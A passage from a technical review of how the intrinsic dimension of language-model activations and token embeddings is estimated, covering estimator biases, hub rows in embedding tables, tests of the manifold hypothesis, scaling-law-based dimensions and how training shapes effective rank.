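Sample size is a more direct reason for doubt. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from solid balls of known dimension, repeating this 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the MLE. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and the error grew steeply as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not fix this. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states more generally that the number of samples TwoNN needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so TwoNN's estimates are best read as lower bounds.

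In many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball, the point closest to the centre is typically about 1% of the way to the edge in two dimensions, about half way in 13, and 91% of the way in 100. In 13 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by $2^{13}$, or 8,192, so a ball of half the radius contains roughly one of the points. On this reckoning, 10,000 samples resolve about 13 dimensions. Beyond that, the neighbourhood is a large part of the whole cloud, and the assumption that density is constant inside it becomes hard to defend.

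That 13 is uncomfortably close to the published figures, and Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) found an even lower limit. Their paper, *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, showed that one standard method cannot return a dimension above $2\log_{10} N$ from $N$ points. The method counts the pairs of points closer together than some distance and infers the dimension from how the count grows with that distance. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and in $d$ dimensions only about one in $10^d$ is closer than a tenth of the cloud's diameter. Finding even one such pair requires $N^2$ to be about as large as $10^d$, which gives the limit. For 10,000 points the limit is 8, the figure that *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) also uses. Eckmann and Ruelle warn that a result at the limit is not evidence of low dimension.

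Their limit applies to the correlation dimension, estimated with the Grassberger–Procaccia algorithm over a tenfold range of distances. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE, which compare distances that may differ by only a few per cent, have no such limit. They can return dimensions in the hundreds from a few thousand points if the ratios of those distances are close enough to 1, but they have a bias that builds up gradually.

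Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, measured the downward bias on artificial clouds of points placed in 768 dimensions, applying TwoNN to groups of at most 800 points. True dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 gave estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. If the bias is similar for real activations, an estimate of about 12 is nearly right, but an estimate of 28 could mean a true dimension of 40. In that case, Mabrok's MLE peaks of 23 to 30 may be about ten too low.

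The same figures help test whether the method alone could make narrow and wide models look alike. Doubling the true dimension from 40 to 80 raised the estimate by about 60%. In Mabrok's families, making the model up to 2.7 times as wide raised the estimate by at most 17%. If local dimension grew in proportion to width, even a biased estimator should have shown a larger increase.

I would use the calibration only for that kind of rough comparison, since the bias depends on the shape of the cloud. It is also not quite safe to call the estimates lower bounds. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) notes that finite samples push nearest-neighbour estimates down while curvature pushes them up, and small-scale noise can push them up as well.

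### A control that would separate sample size from structure

A simple control can show how much of a low estimate comes from sample size. Researchers can compute the mean and covariance of the activations at one layer, draw the same number of artificial points from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and run the same estimator with the same number of neighbours on both clouds. The artificial cloud matches the real one in width and every linear measure of spread. If both clouds give an estimate of about a dozen, the estimate contains no information beyond the covariance and the number of points. If the Gaussian cloud gives a few hundred while the real one gives about a dozen, the real activations must have local structure that the covariance misses.

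Ansuini and colleagues ran this comparison on the image classifier, and the large gap ruled out sample size as the main cause of the low estimate. The result may not hold for language models, because some of their layers concentrate most of their variance in a few directions. A Gaussian cloud with such a covariance could also give a low estimate, so each layer needs its own control.

Even an estimate far below the Gaussian one could reflect either a smooth low-dimensional surface or clumps in the data. Activations for the same word tend to gather in clumps, which a single Gaussian cloud doesn't have. Sampling the comparison points from a separate Gaussian for each final word would help distinguish the two explanations.

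### How word variety changes what is measured

Osman and colleagues show how much these clumps matter. They cut Wikipedia text into four-sentence samples and ended each one at a chosen noun in the fourth sentence, so that the noun was the last token the model processed. They built eleven clouds of 10,000 activations each. In one cloud every sample ended with the same noun, in another no two samples did, and the other nine fell in between. The preceding sentences varied freely in every cloud. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and checked the results on seven other models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Pythia families.

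Suppose a cloud has $N$ samples and $n$ different nouns, so that each noun appears $m = N/n$ times. Every activation has only $m-1$ companions with the same final noun. If these are its closest neighbours, an estimator that looks no farther than the $k$-th neighbour stays among them as long as $k$ is less than $m$. It then measures how one word's activation varies with context. When $k$ reaches $m$, the farther of GRIDE's two neighbours has to be a different word, and when $k$ reaches $2m$ both do. From there on, the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged relative to each other. The switch begins at

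$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 samples, that is about 78 nouns when $k$ is 128 and about 20 when $k$ is 512. The formula has no adjustable constants, and the switch came where it predicted in all eight models and at all six scales tested. The switch also came in the same place with the MLE, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words.

Adding more nouns lowers the estimate while the neighbours share a noun, probably because each noun's clump has fewer points. Once the neighbours have different nouns, adding more raises the estimate.

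A comparison of nouns with prepositions shows how dimension estimates can easily mislead. In ordinary text, nouns had a clearly higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. With $k = 128$ neighbours, a typical preposition had more than 200 samples of the same word to draw neighbours from, while a typical noun had about four. The preposition estimate therefore measured how a single word varies across contexts, while the noun estimate measured how many different words are arranged. When Osman and colleagues gave both classes 25 words with 400 samples each, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

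Most published sets of last-token activations mix points whose neighbours share their final word with points whose neighbours don't. If 500 of 10,000 passages end in "the", their activations mostly have each other as neighbours, while the activation for a word that ends only one passage has only neighbours from other words. A single dimension estimate for the layer averages over both kinds of point.

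The assumption that a word's activations cluster together holds almost perfectly in early and middle layers, but weakens in the final layers. There, for the words whose activations vary most, only 20% to 40% of the relevant neighbours come from the same word, though this is still hundreds of times more than chance.

Osman and colleagues also found that the estimate levels off once the cloud contains enough different nouns, and they take this as a sign that their samples are large enough. This is weak evidence because every cloud had 10,000 points, so the levelling off shows only that replacing repeated nouns with new ones eventually stops changing the estimate. Testing whether 10,000 points are enough would require varying the number of points.

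### Vocabulary embeddings as a test case

Dimension estimates for vocabulary embeddings don't depend on a choice of texts. The embeddings form a fixed table with one row per token, and anyone with the model's weights can measure all of it. Published estimates still range from about 5 to over 4,000, although estimators that measured a single well-defined number ought to agree on such a table.

In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of each token. The slope of the log of this count against log $r$ gives the dimension. For tokens without digits, the median dimension was 498 in GPT-2, which has a width of 768. It was 10.5 in Llemma-7B and 5.6 in Mistral-7B, which both have a width of 4,096.

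The slope often changed abruptly with distance, and the dimension varied from one part of a table to another. The researchers concluded that the tokens lie on a stratified space, a shape made by joining manifolds of different dimensions. For example, a balloon on a string joins a two-dimensional skin to a one-dimensional string, and the knot between them looks like neither.

Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, describe the pieces of Llemma-7B's table as having dimension 14 or less, but this holds only at larger distances. Close to a token, the dimension is much higher, and they interpret the extra dimensions as mostly noise. As evidence, they prompted the model with each token and recorded the probabilities of the top three tokens at 30 positions of the response, which gave 90 numbers per token. The dimension of the resulting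 set of points was close to the larger-distance figure, so the model's behaviour seems to depend mainly on the coarser structure.

Estimates at the two scales can differ greatly. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports a median estimated dimension for Llemma-7B of 4,096 at small distances and 11 at larger ones. The 2024 estimate of 10.5 for the same embedding table had left out each token's nearest 100 neighbours because they were all at nearly the same distance. When a hundred tokens appear at once as the radius grows, the slope is almost vertical, so the estimated dimension is huge.

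Quemy found a cause for this kind of inflation in other models. Many tables contain a hub, a group of rows much shorter than the rest and so close to the origin. Two ordinary rows of length $\rho$ are usually almost perpendicular, so they are about $1.41\rho$ apart, but a hub row is only about $\rho$ from either. An ordinary token's nearest neighbours are therefore all hub rows at nearly equal distances, which makes the estimated dimension high.

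With all rows included, the MLE rose from 27 to 122 across six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, matching an earlier published result. Removing the shortest tenth of the rows kept it between 10 and 17. In Qwen3.8-27B, the same removal lowered the MLE from 754 to 74. Removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly, and putting back a quarter of the short rows reversed most or all of the drop. Scaling every row to the same length, without removing any, also lowered the Pythia estimates to between 10 and 17.

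Small samples usually make the estimate too low, but a hub can reverse this effect. TwoNN estimated 161 dimensions for 1,000 random rows of the smallest Pythia table, 28 for 16,000 rows and 14 for the full table of about 50,000.

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-distilled models. They found that vocabulary embeddings had a local dimension close to the full width, while the activations produced during reasoning often had fewer than ten dimensions. They conclude that the models have a rich space available and compress it when they reason. Yet Quemy's estimates for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from one of the same model families, were 16 and 20 in a width of 896.

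Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Ma and colleagues used a different neighbour-based estimator and took the plain mean over all tokens, which a minority of very high values can dominate. For GPT-2, Quemy's estimates for the whole table were 11 and 15, but when each token was measured separately, 22% had estimates above 300. Those tokens alone would bring a plain mean to at least 66. Removing the short rows left no token above 300. Repeating the measurements of Ma and colleagues without the short rows would show whether the contrast with reasoning remains.

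| Study | Table and width | What was measured | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 768 | Median over tokens without digits | 498 |
| Quemy | GPT-2, 768 | Whole table, TwoNN and MLE | 11 and 15 |
| Robinson and colleagues, 2025 | Llemma-7B, 4,096 | Median at small distances | 4,096 |
| Robinson and colleagues, 2025 | Llemma-7B, 4,096 | Median at larger distances | 11 |
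| Ma and colleagues | Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-distilled models | Plain mean over tokens | Near the full width |
| Quemy | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 896 | Whole table, TwoNN and MLE | 16 and 20 |

Hubs make estimates too high, so they can't explain the low estimates for activations. Quemy measured only the embedding tables and did not follow the short rows into later layers.

### The rejection of the manifold hypothesis

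The tokens may not lie on a manifold of any dimension. Robinson and colleagues tested this statistically, using the plots of count against distance. Around any point of a gently curved manifold, the slope should stay constant over short distances, so a significant change of slope is evidence against such a manifold. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma-7B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 54 in Pythia-6.9B.

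These rejections involve only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to look flat around every point, so even a few genuine exceptions rule one out. The rejections also seem to have little to do with the hub. When Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, removing the short rows cut the median small-distance dimension from 507 to 41, but the number of rejections only fell from three to two.

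Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. A manifold with very tight bends could also fail it, and a rejection does not show what shape the tokens have instead. A finite table of tokens has an exact dimension of zero, so the hypothesis can only mean that the tokens look like a sample from some smooth shape.

It is less clear whether the irregular points affect later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that a generic transformer carries them through to its output if the response is long enough and fits in the context window. For GPT-2, their small-distance dimension of 389 would require a response of 1,038 tokens, longer than the model's window of 1,024. Quemy's figure of 41 would require about 110 tokens. "Generic" here means all transformers outside a negligible set, and training could in principle produce one of the exceptions. Still, the result makes it harder to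 believe Mabrok's strong form of the hypothesis, in which each layer's activations fill one smooth manifold. The activations could instead form a union of manifolds or a stratified space.

### What the estimates can support

The low estimates reflect a property of the activations, because the known bias is too small to make several hundred dimensions look like a dozen. At the scales researchers have sampled, activations are locally concentrated in few dimensions.

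The exact number can change with the scale or the mix of final words, so it is not a fixed property of the model. An explanation of the gap therefore has to account for why local dimensions are in the tens when the width is in the thousands, and why they barely depend on width, but it does not have to explain why an estimate is 12 rather than 20.

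## Whether language itself has few degrees of freedom

Narrow and wide models learn from much the same text. If that text varies in only a few ways, this could explain why activations have a low local dimension and why that dimension barely changes with model width. On this view, a few underlying variables, such as topic, grammar and the writer's purpose, produce a text. A good predictor needs to keep only the information that helps predict later tokens, so its activations should vary in only a few independent ways.

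Lee and colleagues base the claim about variables on the small number of grammatical rules. But a few rules can still allow many choices. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players make a new choice at every move, and a writer makes one at almost every word. The argument holds only if, at any point in a text, few of the earlier choices still affect what comes next.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a predictor keeps only the information it needs. Training penalises prediction errors, so it discourages a model from dropping useful information. Keeping useless information as well does not necessarily cause more errors if the model has room for both, as it often does with thousands of coordinates.

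### Artificial text from a known source

Researchers can test this step on artificial text, where they know exactly what information a perfect predictor would have to keep. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move.

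One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, the machine can't have been about to emit its fixed 0, and the digit is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one. The reader's probabilities for the machine's next move are now 2/3 for a random digit and 1/3 for the fixed 0. This list of probabilities is the reader's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

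$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

When a process has three hidden states, the probabilities of two determine the third, so every belief state lies on a flat triangle, however long the text. In one such process, the belief states form a fractal pattern on the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's 64-coordinate activations at the last layer to the correct belief states, and the map recovered the pattern. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs and fitted again, the new map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not produced the pattern.

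The model's activations therefore contain the information it needs. The fit doesn't show that they contain nothing else, because it finds the two directions that best match the belief states and ignores how much the activations vary in the other 62.

Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 possible belief states, which fit in four dimensions, and many of them lead to the same prediction for the next token. The model's last layer did not preserve all the distinctions between these states, but the activations from all layers together did. By the last layer, the model seems to have dropped distinctions that no longer mattered for predicting the next token.

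The theory does not give a dimension for real text. Belief states over $k$ hidden states can span up to $k-1$ dimensions, and a machine that produced English would need an enormous number of states. The belief states might still have a low local dimension because of how they are arranged, but nobody can work out that arrangement without knowing the machine.

### From scaling laws to a dimension

A less direct approach starts from how quickly models improve as they grow. The loss $L$ of language models (the average prediction error that training reduces) falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent $\alpha$ depends on the dimension of the data.

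Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1. It cuts this $d$-dimensional cube into about $N$ small cubes, since it has $N$ parameters to adjust, and fits a linear function in each one. The small cubes have sides of length $s = N^{-1/d}$. A smooth function departs from a good linear fit by an amount proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $s^4$:

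$$L \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

The loss used for language models follows the same rule. When errors are small, it exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to the square of the error in the predicted probabilities. Sharma and Kaplan then assume that a network maps its data onto a $d$-dimensional manifold, which replaces the cube. Halving $s$ requires $2^d$ times as many parameters, so the loss falls more slowly with added parameters when $d$ is high.

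If the model fits only a constant in each small cube, the error is proportional to $s$ and the loss falls as $N^{-2/d}$. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) and *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) use this 2/d rule. Both assume only that the function has a limited slope, while the 4/d rule also needs the slope to change smoothly. None of the three papers measures how smooth the function from text to predictions is, so the choice of rule is partly a guess.

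Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models in 2020, which means that ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. This implies a dimension of 53 under the 4/d rule and 26 under the 2/d rule. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues matched the amount of training data to the size of each model, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Their exponent, about 0.35, implies a dimension of about 11 or 6. Miñoza and colleagues also list exponents for mathematics problems and video:

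| Data | Exponent | Dimension under 4/d | Dimension under 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 2020 | 0.076 | 53 | 26 |
| Language, compute-optimal | 0.35 | 11 | 6 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.38 | 11 | 5 |
| Video | 0.24 | 17 | 8 |

Miñoza and colleagues say the two language exponents differ because the 2020 study gave its largest models too little data. The 2020 curve also lacks a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues include for the loss no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The theory describes only the removable loss, so the later exponent is probably the better one to use. Miñoza and colleagues treat the implied dimensions as order-of-magnitude estimates.

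### Comparing predicted and measured dimensions

The 4/d rule works well when researchers control the number of variables. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate a randomly initialised network with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the local dimension of the trained networks' activations, and it closely matched $4/\alpha$. The estimate rose by only about 10% from the smallest network to the largest, much as local dimension in language models barely changes with width. However, the inputs contained no irrelevant variation for the networks to discard.

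The match was much worse for language. Sharma and Kaplan took the last token's activation from 10,000 text sequences in the smallest GPT-2 and estimated a dimension above 90, while the rule gives 53. Their estimate is far above most others for language models, and they consider their estimators unreliable above about 20 dimensions. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, the estimate was about 7. Mabrok's peak of 19 for the same model may lie between the two because it came from a cloud that mixed tokens from the same and different passages. But other last-token clouds have given much lower estimates in other models, and it isn't clear why Sharma and Kaplan's was so high.

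Havrilla and Liao tested a related rule for how performance improves with more training data, which predicts an exponent of $2/(2+d)$. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple children's stories, varying the amount of data a thousandfold. They estimated $d$ from the final-layer activations of a trained model. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the observed ones, which lay between 0.10 and 0.15. The stories had the lowest dimension, and models trained on them improved fastest as data increased.

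This is the best agreement anyone has reported for language, but the test is not very precise. They measured a dimension of 15.6 for web text, which predicts an exponent of 0.114. An error of 0.02 either way in the exponent corresponds to dimensions from about 13 to 20. A dimension of 100 would give an exponent of 0.02, so the test does exclude values that high if the rule is right.

Havrilla and Liao's rule for model size was less accurate. For a dimension of 15.6, it predicts an exponent of 0.13, but the exponent measured in 2020 was 0.076. For GPT-2-style models, they therefore measured a lower dimension than their rule implies, while Sharma and Kaplan measured a higher one than theirs implies. Havrilla and Liao suggest that the largest models may have had too little training and that the unpredictability of text may have affected the fit.

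A more basic problem is that both rules only set a minimum on how fast the loss can fall, so $\alpha$ is at least $4/d$ and $d$ is at least $4/\alpha$. A function with a simple structure can be learned faster. In one of Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the target was the sum of a function of three variables and a function of six others. The dimension of the activations was close to the total for the two parts, but the exponent depended only on the larger part. Text could therefore have hundreds of dimensions and still produce the exponents in the table, if the function the model has to learn were simple enough.

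*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to the amount of data and gives some evidence that the dimension is a property of the data. In image networks, merging the categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, but switching to other images or adding noise to them changed it considerably. The paper also shows that linear models follow the same power laws when the eigenvalues of the feature covariance fall off as a power law. A smooth low-dimensional manifold would produce such eigenvalues, but so could other kinds of data. The exponent alone therefore can't show whether the data has few local dimensions or only unevenly spread variance.

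The dimensions implied for language range from 6 to 53, and most direct estimates lie between 5 and 40. If the limits are close to the true values, both ranges put the number far below the width, but they are too wide to support a more specific conclusion.

### Changing the text

If the text determines the dimension of the activations, changing the text while keeping the model fixed should change that dimension. Lee and colleagues built sentences from a template with 12 slots, each with its own list of 50 words. They then tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, so that choosing one word in a group fixed the others. For example, "strong Thai doctor" could appear but "strong French doctor" could not. This reduced the free choices in a sentence from 12 to 6, 4 or 3 without changing how often each word appeared. They ran sets of 10,000 sentences through Pythia models and used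 TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last-token activations.

Sentences with fewer free choices had a lower local dimension. Going from 12 choices to 3 lowered it by about 25 in the trained models. The sentences with 12 choices must therefore have had a dimension above 25, more than twice their number of choices. A single choice among 50 words can add more than one dimension because the 50 resulting activations can be scattered in many directions.

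Part of the fall may come from differences in how densely packed the point clouds were. With three free choices, only 125,000 different sentences are possible, so a typical sentence in a sample of 10,000 has about a dozen others that differ from it in just one group of four words. With 12 free choices, the most similar sentences in the sample share only three or four of the 12 words. The estimate depends on scale, and the neighbours used to compute it are much closer with three choices than with 12.

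Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence. The local dimension fell, while the number of linear directions needed to explain 99% of the variance rose. A simple count of degrees of freedom would predict a higher local dimension, because shuffling keeps the word choices and adds a random order. Lee and colleagues conclude that local dimension reflects the meaning a model builds by combining words, while linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text.

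To support this, they used the compressed size of each dataset as a measure of surface variety. In the four largest models, its correlation with the linear dimension was between 0.86 and 0.96. Its correlation with the local dimension was almost zero.

The shuffled sentences also end in more varied words, which Osman and colleagues found can lower the estimate. Every intact sentence ends with one of 50 nouns for jobs, while a shuffled one can end with any word in the template. This could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because Cheng and colleagues saw the same fall in ordinary passages cut off after 20 tokens, where shuffling should hardly change the mix of final words.

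Pedashenko and colleagues investigated why the dimension is lower for scientific prose than for fiction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with a recognisable meaning for each direction. Directions linked to a formal tone, report templates and statistics lowered the dimension, while those linked to a personal voice, emotion and storytelling raised it. These effects are causal, because adding the directions to a model's activations as it read changed the dimension as expected. But adding them changes only how the model represents a text, while the text itself stays the same.

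These experiments show that a text's content affects the estimated dimension, but they explain differences between texts better than they explain the overall level. The average gap between scientific and creative writing is only about 2.5 dimensions. Even the least constrained template sentences, whose words were connected only by grammar and rough plausibility, had an estimated dimension far below the width of the larger models.

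### The correlation dimension of text

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, tried to measure the dimension of language by treating a text as a path. At each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and this list of probabilities is a point on the path. They defined the distance between two such points, $p$ and $q$, as

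$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos \sum_{w} \sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is zero when the predictions are identical and greatest when they have no possible next word in common. They then estimated the correlation dimension by counting close pairs, the method to which Eckmann and Ruelle's limit applies.

The measured dimension was about 6.5 across 144 books, with averages of 5.8 for German, 6.4 for English, 6.8 for Chinese and 7.3 for Japanese. The English average stayed about the same from the smallest GPT-2 to a model with 34 billion parameters. A dimension of 6.5 means that halving the distance at which predictions can be told apart would make about 90 times as many contexts distinguishable.

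The result depends on which positions are included. They left out every position where the model gave one word a probability of at least 0.5. With those positions included, the dimension at small distances fell below 2. They argue that such positions reflect the statistics of single words more than the development of the text.

A later paper, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025), used a different distance, based on log probabilities, and again found values near 6.5 for well-trained models. The value for programming languages was about 5. Mamba, one of the models tested, doesn't use attention, but its value for a sample article was close to that of the transformers. This makes it less likely that attention causes the low dimension.

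The correlation dimension is close to the local dimension of activations when both come from single texts. Sharma and Kaplan found a local dimension of about 7 for one passage, and the averages of Pedashenko and colleagues range from 8 to 10.5. If a model's activations vary in few more ways than its predictions do, then the model keeps little that is irrelevant to prediction, at least at the scales these methods can detect. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, texts and estimators. It also applies only within a text, so it is weak evidence about sets of activations taken from thousands of separate prompts.

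### Why the text is not enough

A model's activations can have a high dimension even if the text has a low one. Du and Tanaka-Ishii showed this for predictions by giving the largest GPT-2 random weights and running it on the same English books. The average correlation dimension rose from about 6.4 to 80. The exact value of 80 is doubtful, because by Eckmann and Ruelle's limit this method can measure dimensions only up to about 10 from 150,000 points, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Since the text was the same, the low value must depend on what the model learned.

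Researchers also cannot measure the dimension of text without first choosing how to represent it as numbers. A digital photograph is already a list of numbers, so they can measure distances between photographs directly, but words have no built-in distances. Havrilla and Liao say they cannot estimate the dimension of text directly, so they use a trained model's activations instead. If those activations have a low dimension, explaining it by the low dimension of the text is circular, because the estimate for the text came from the same activations.

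Earlier researchers avoided language models by representing paragraphs as word counts, and found dimensions between about 8 and 20. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii point out that using the logarithms of the counts could change the answer greatly. Their own measure depends on a language model, and they describe it as the complexity of a text as a model perceives it. The dimension was about 3 when the model could see only one token of preceding text, rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, and settled near 6.5 with longer contexts.

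Experiments on artificial text could avoid this circularity. Researchers could take a process like those Shai and colleagues used, add variation that does not affect future tokens, train models of several widths on the resulting text, and estimate the local dimension of their activations. If the estimate stayed the same however much of this variation they added, the models would be discarding it, and the structure of the source would explain the low dimension. If the estimate rose, the explanation would have to include some other limit on what models keep.

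## How training shapes the dimension of activations

Training itself could limit what a model keeps. A model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, start out random, and gradient descent changes them in small steps that reduce the prediction error. Many settings of the weights would predict text about equally well, but gradient descent reaches some more easily than others, and those might be the ones that give activations few local dimensions.

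Researchers have tracked effective rank through training much more closely than local dimension, so most of the evidence is about how variance is spread across the whole set of activations.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues studied checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training. The checkpoints came from OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and from Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model, kept the last token's activation at the last layer, and computed the effective rank of these activations.

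The prediction error fell almost continuously, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first collapse came at the start of training, while the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) was still rising. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint from this period produced repetitive text that did not depend on its context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold before shrinking as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The larger OLMo-2 model showed further rises and falls late in training. The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, and it persisted when the dataset or the number and length of the passages changed.

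The expansion happened while the models were learning short phrases. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup method, which finds the longest recent stretch of the text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On trivia questions, that stretch was most often four tokens long. The two sets of predictions agreed most late in the expansion. Most of the improvement on the trivia questions came during the compression.

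Across the checkpoints of each model, accuracy on science questions correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between -0.62 and -0.89. This is weak evidence that compression improves accuracy, since any two quantities that drift steadily over training will correlate. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, saw the same rise and later fall in a model with 254 million parameters. They trained it four times on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One run started from random weights, and the other three from weights first trained on artificial symbols (logical derivations, nested brackets or simple algorithms). During the fall, the model that started with logic had the lowest effective rank. Its final perplexity was 11.07, the same as that of the model that started with brackets.

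Two models with the same design can train on the same text and predict it equally well, yet use the directions in their activation space differently, so the text and the quality of the predictions don't determine the effective rank. But each starting point had only one full run, so chance could account for part of the difference.

### A toy model of the three phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. The model computes a feature vector as a linear function of each input, and this vector represents the activation. It then multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does. The inputs are at right angles to one another, so learning one example doesn't interfere with the others.

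Let $F$ hold the feature vectors, one row per example, and let $A$ hold the prediction errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct token and minus 0 for every other token. Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving the correct token a low probability. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

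$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A$$

The update to each matrix contains the other matrix, so each grows faster when the other is large. The difference $F^\top F - WW^\top$ stays constant throughout training. If it starts at zero, the two matrices always have the same singular values, which measure how far each matrix stretches along its main directions. The $i$-th singular value then changes as

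$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i, \qquad g_i = u_i^\top A\, v_i$$

Here $u_i$ describes how much each example uses direction $i$, and $v_i$ describes which tokens that direction favours. The quantity $-g_i$ is large when strengthening the direction would correct a lot of the remaining error.

The model learns to distinguish frequent tokens first because they account for more of the error. At the start of training, it gives every token about the same probability, so a token that is correct in 1,000 examples contributes about 100 times as much error as one that is correct in 10. The directions that distinguish frequent tokens therefore grow fastest.

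In the formula, each direction also grows in proportion to its current size. The effective rank changes because the remaining error makes $g_i$ larger for some directions than for others. If $g_i were the same for every direction, the effective rank would stay the same, because growing every direction by, say, 10% would not change their shares of the variance.

In the simulation, the features for frequent tokens separate first, and the main directions of $F$ and $W$ line up. Both matrices then expand as the model becomes more confident about the frequent tokens, which raises the effective rank. Rare tokens separate last. Because there are fewer feature dimensions than tokens, the model has to reuse existing directions, and it puts most of the new information into the largest one. After about 200 steps, the gap between the first and second singular values widens and the effective rank falls.

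The researchers then removed the ingredients one at a time. When every token was equally frequent, the effective rank kept growing without compression. The same happened when the model had three feature dimensions for four tokens. This model had no bottleneck, because softmax depends only on the differences between the four scores, and three dimensions are enough to represent those. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error also prevented compression, and when token frequencies were unequal, the model trained this way learned only the most frequent tokens.

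Real language models have all three ingredients: very unequal token frequencies, far fewer coordinates than tokens, and the cross-entropy loss. This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing an ingredient from a real model. The toy model also leaves out attention, nonlinear layers and any interference between examples.

Even if the explanation is right, it is about effective rank rather than local dimension. Stretching some directions more than others could change the local dimension estimated at a fixed scale, but effective rank changes only two- to threefold, while the width of these models is often more than a hundred times the local dimension. The toy model also has no curved surfaces or separate sheets that could keep the local dimension small.

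### Low-rank bias in deeper networks

Depth strengthens the advantage of large directions. A network with no nonlinear steps between its $L$ matrices computes their product. If the matrices start in balance, as in the toy model, each singular value $s$ of the product grows at a rate proportional to $s^{2-2/L}$ times the error it could correct. With two matrices, the exponent is 1, which is proportional growth again. With three, it is 4/3, so if two directions have sizes 0.1 and 0.01 and could correct the same amount of error, the larger grows about 2.2 times as fast relative to its size. Small directions fall behind, so the network tends to fit the data with a few directions before it uses others.

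Huh and colleagues reported in 2021 that deep nonlinear networks also tend towards low-rank solutions. In 2022 Jacot proposed a measure called bottleneck rank, the smallest $k$ for which a function can be split into a map from the input to $k$ numbers and a map from those numbers to the output. Jacot gave theoretical reasons to expect very deep, fully connected networks to favour functions with low bottleneck rank when training penalises large weights.

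Bottleneck rank is more relevant to local dimension than effective rank is. If a smooth function computes its outputs from only $k$ intermediate numbers, those outputs have a local dimension of at most $k$, however many directions they span.

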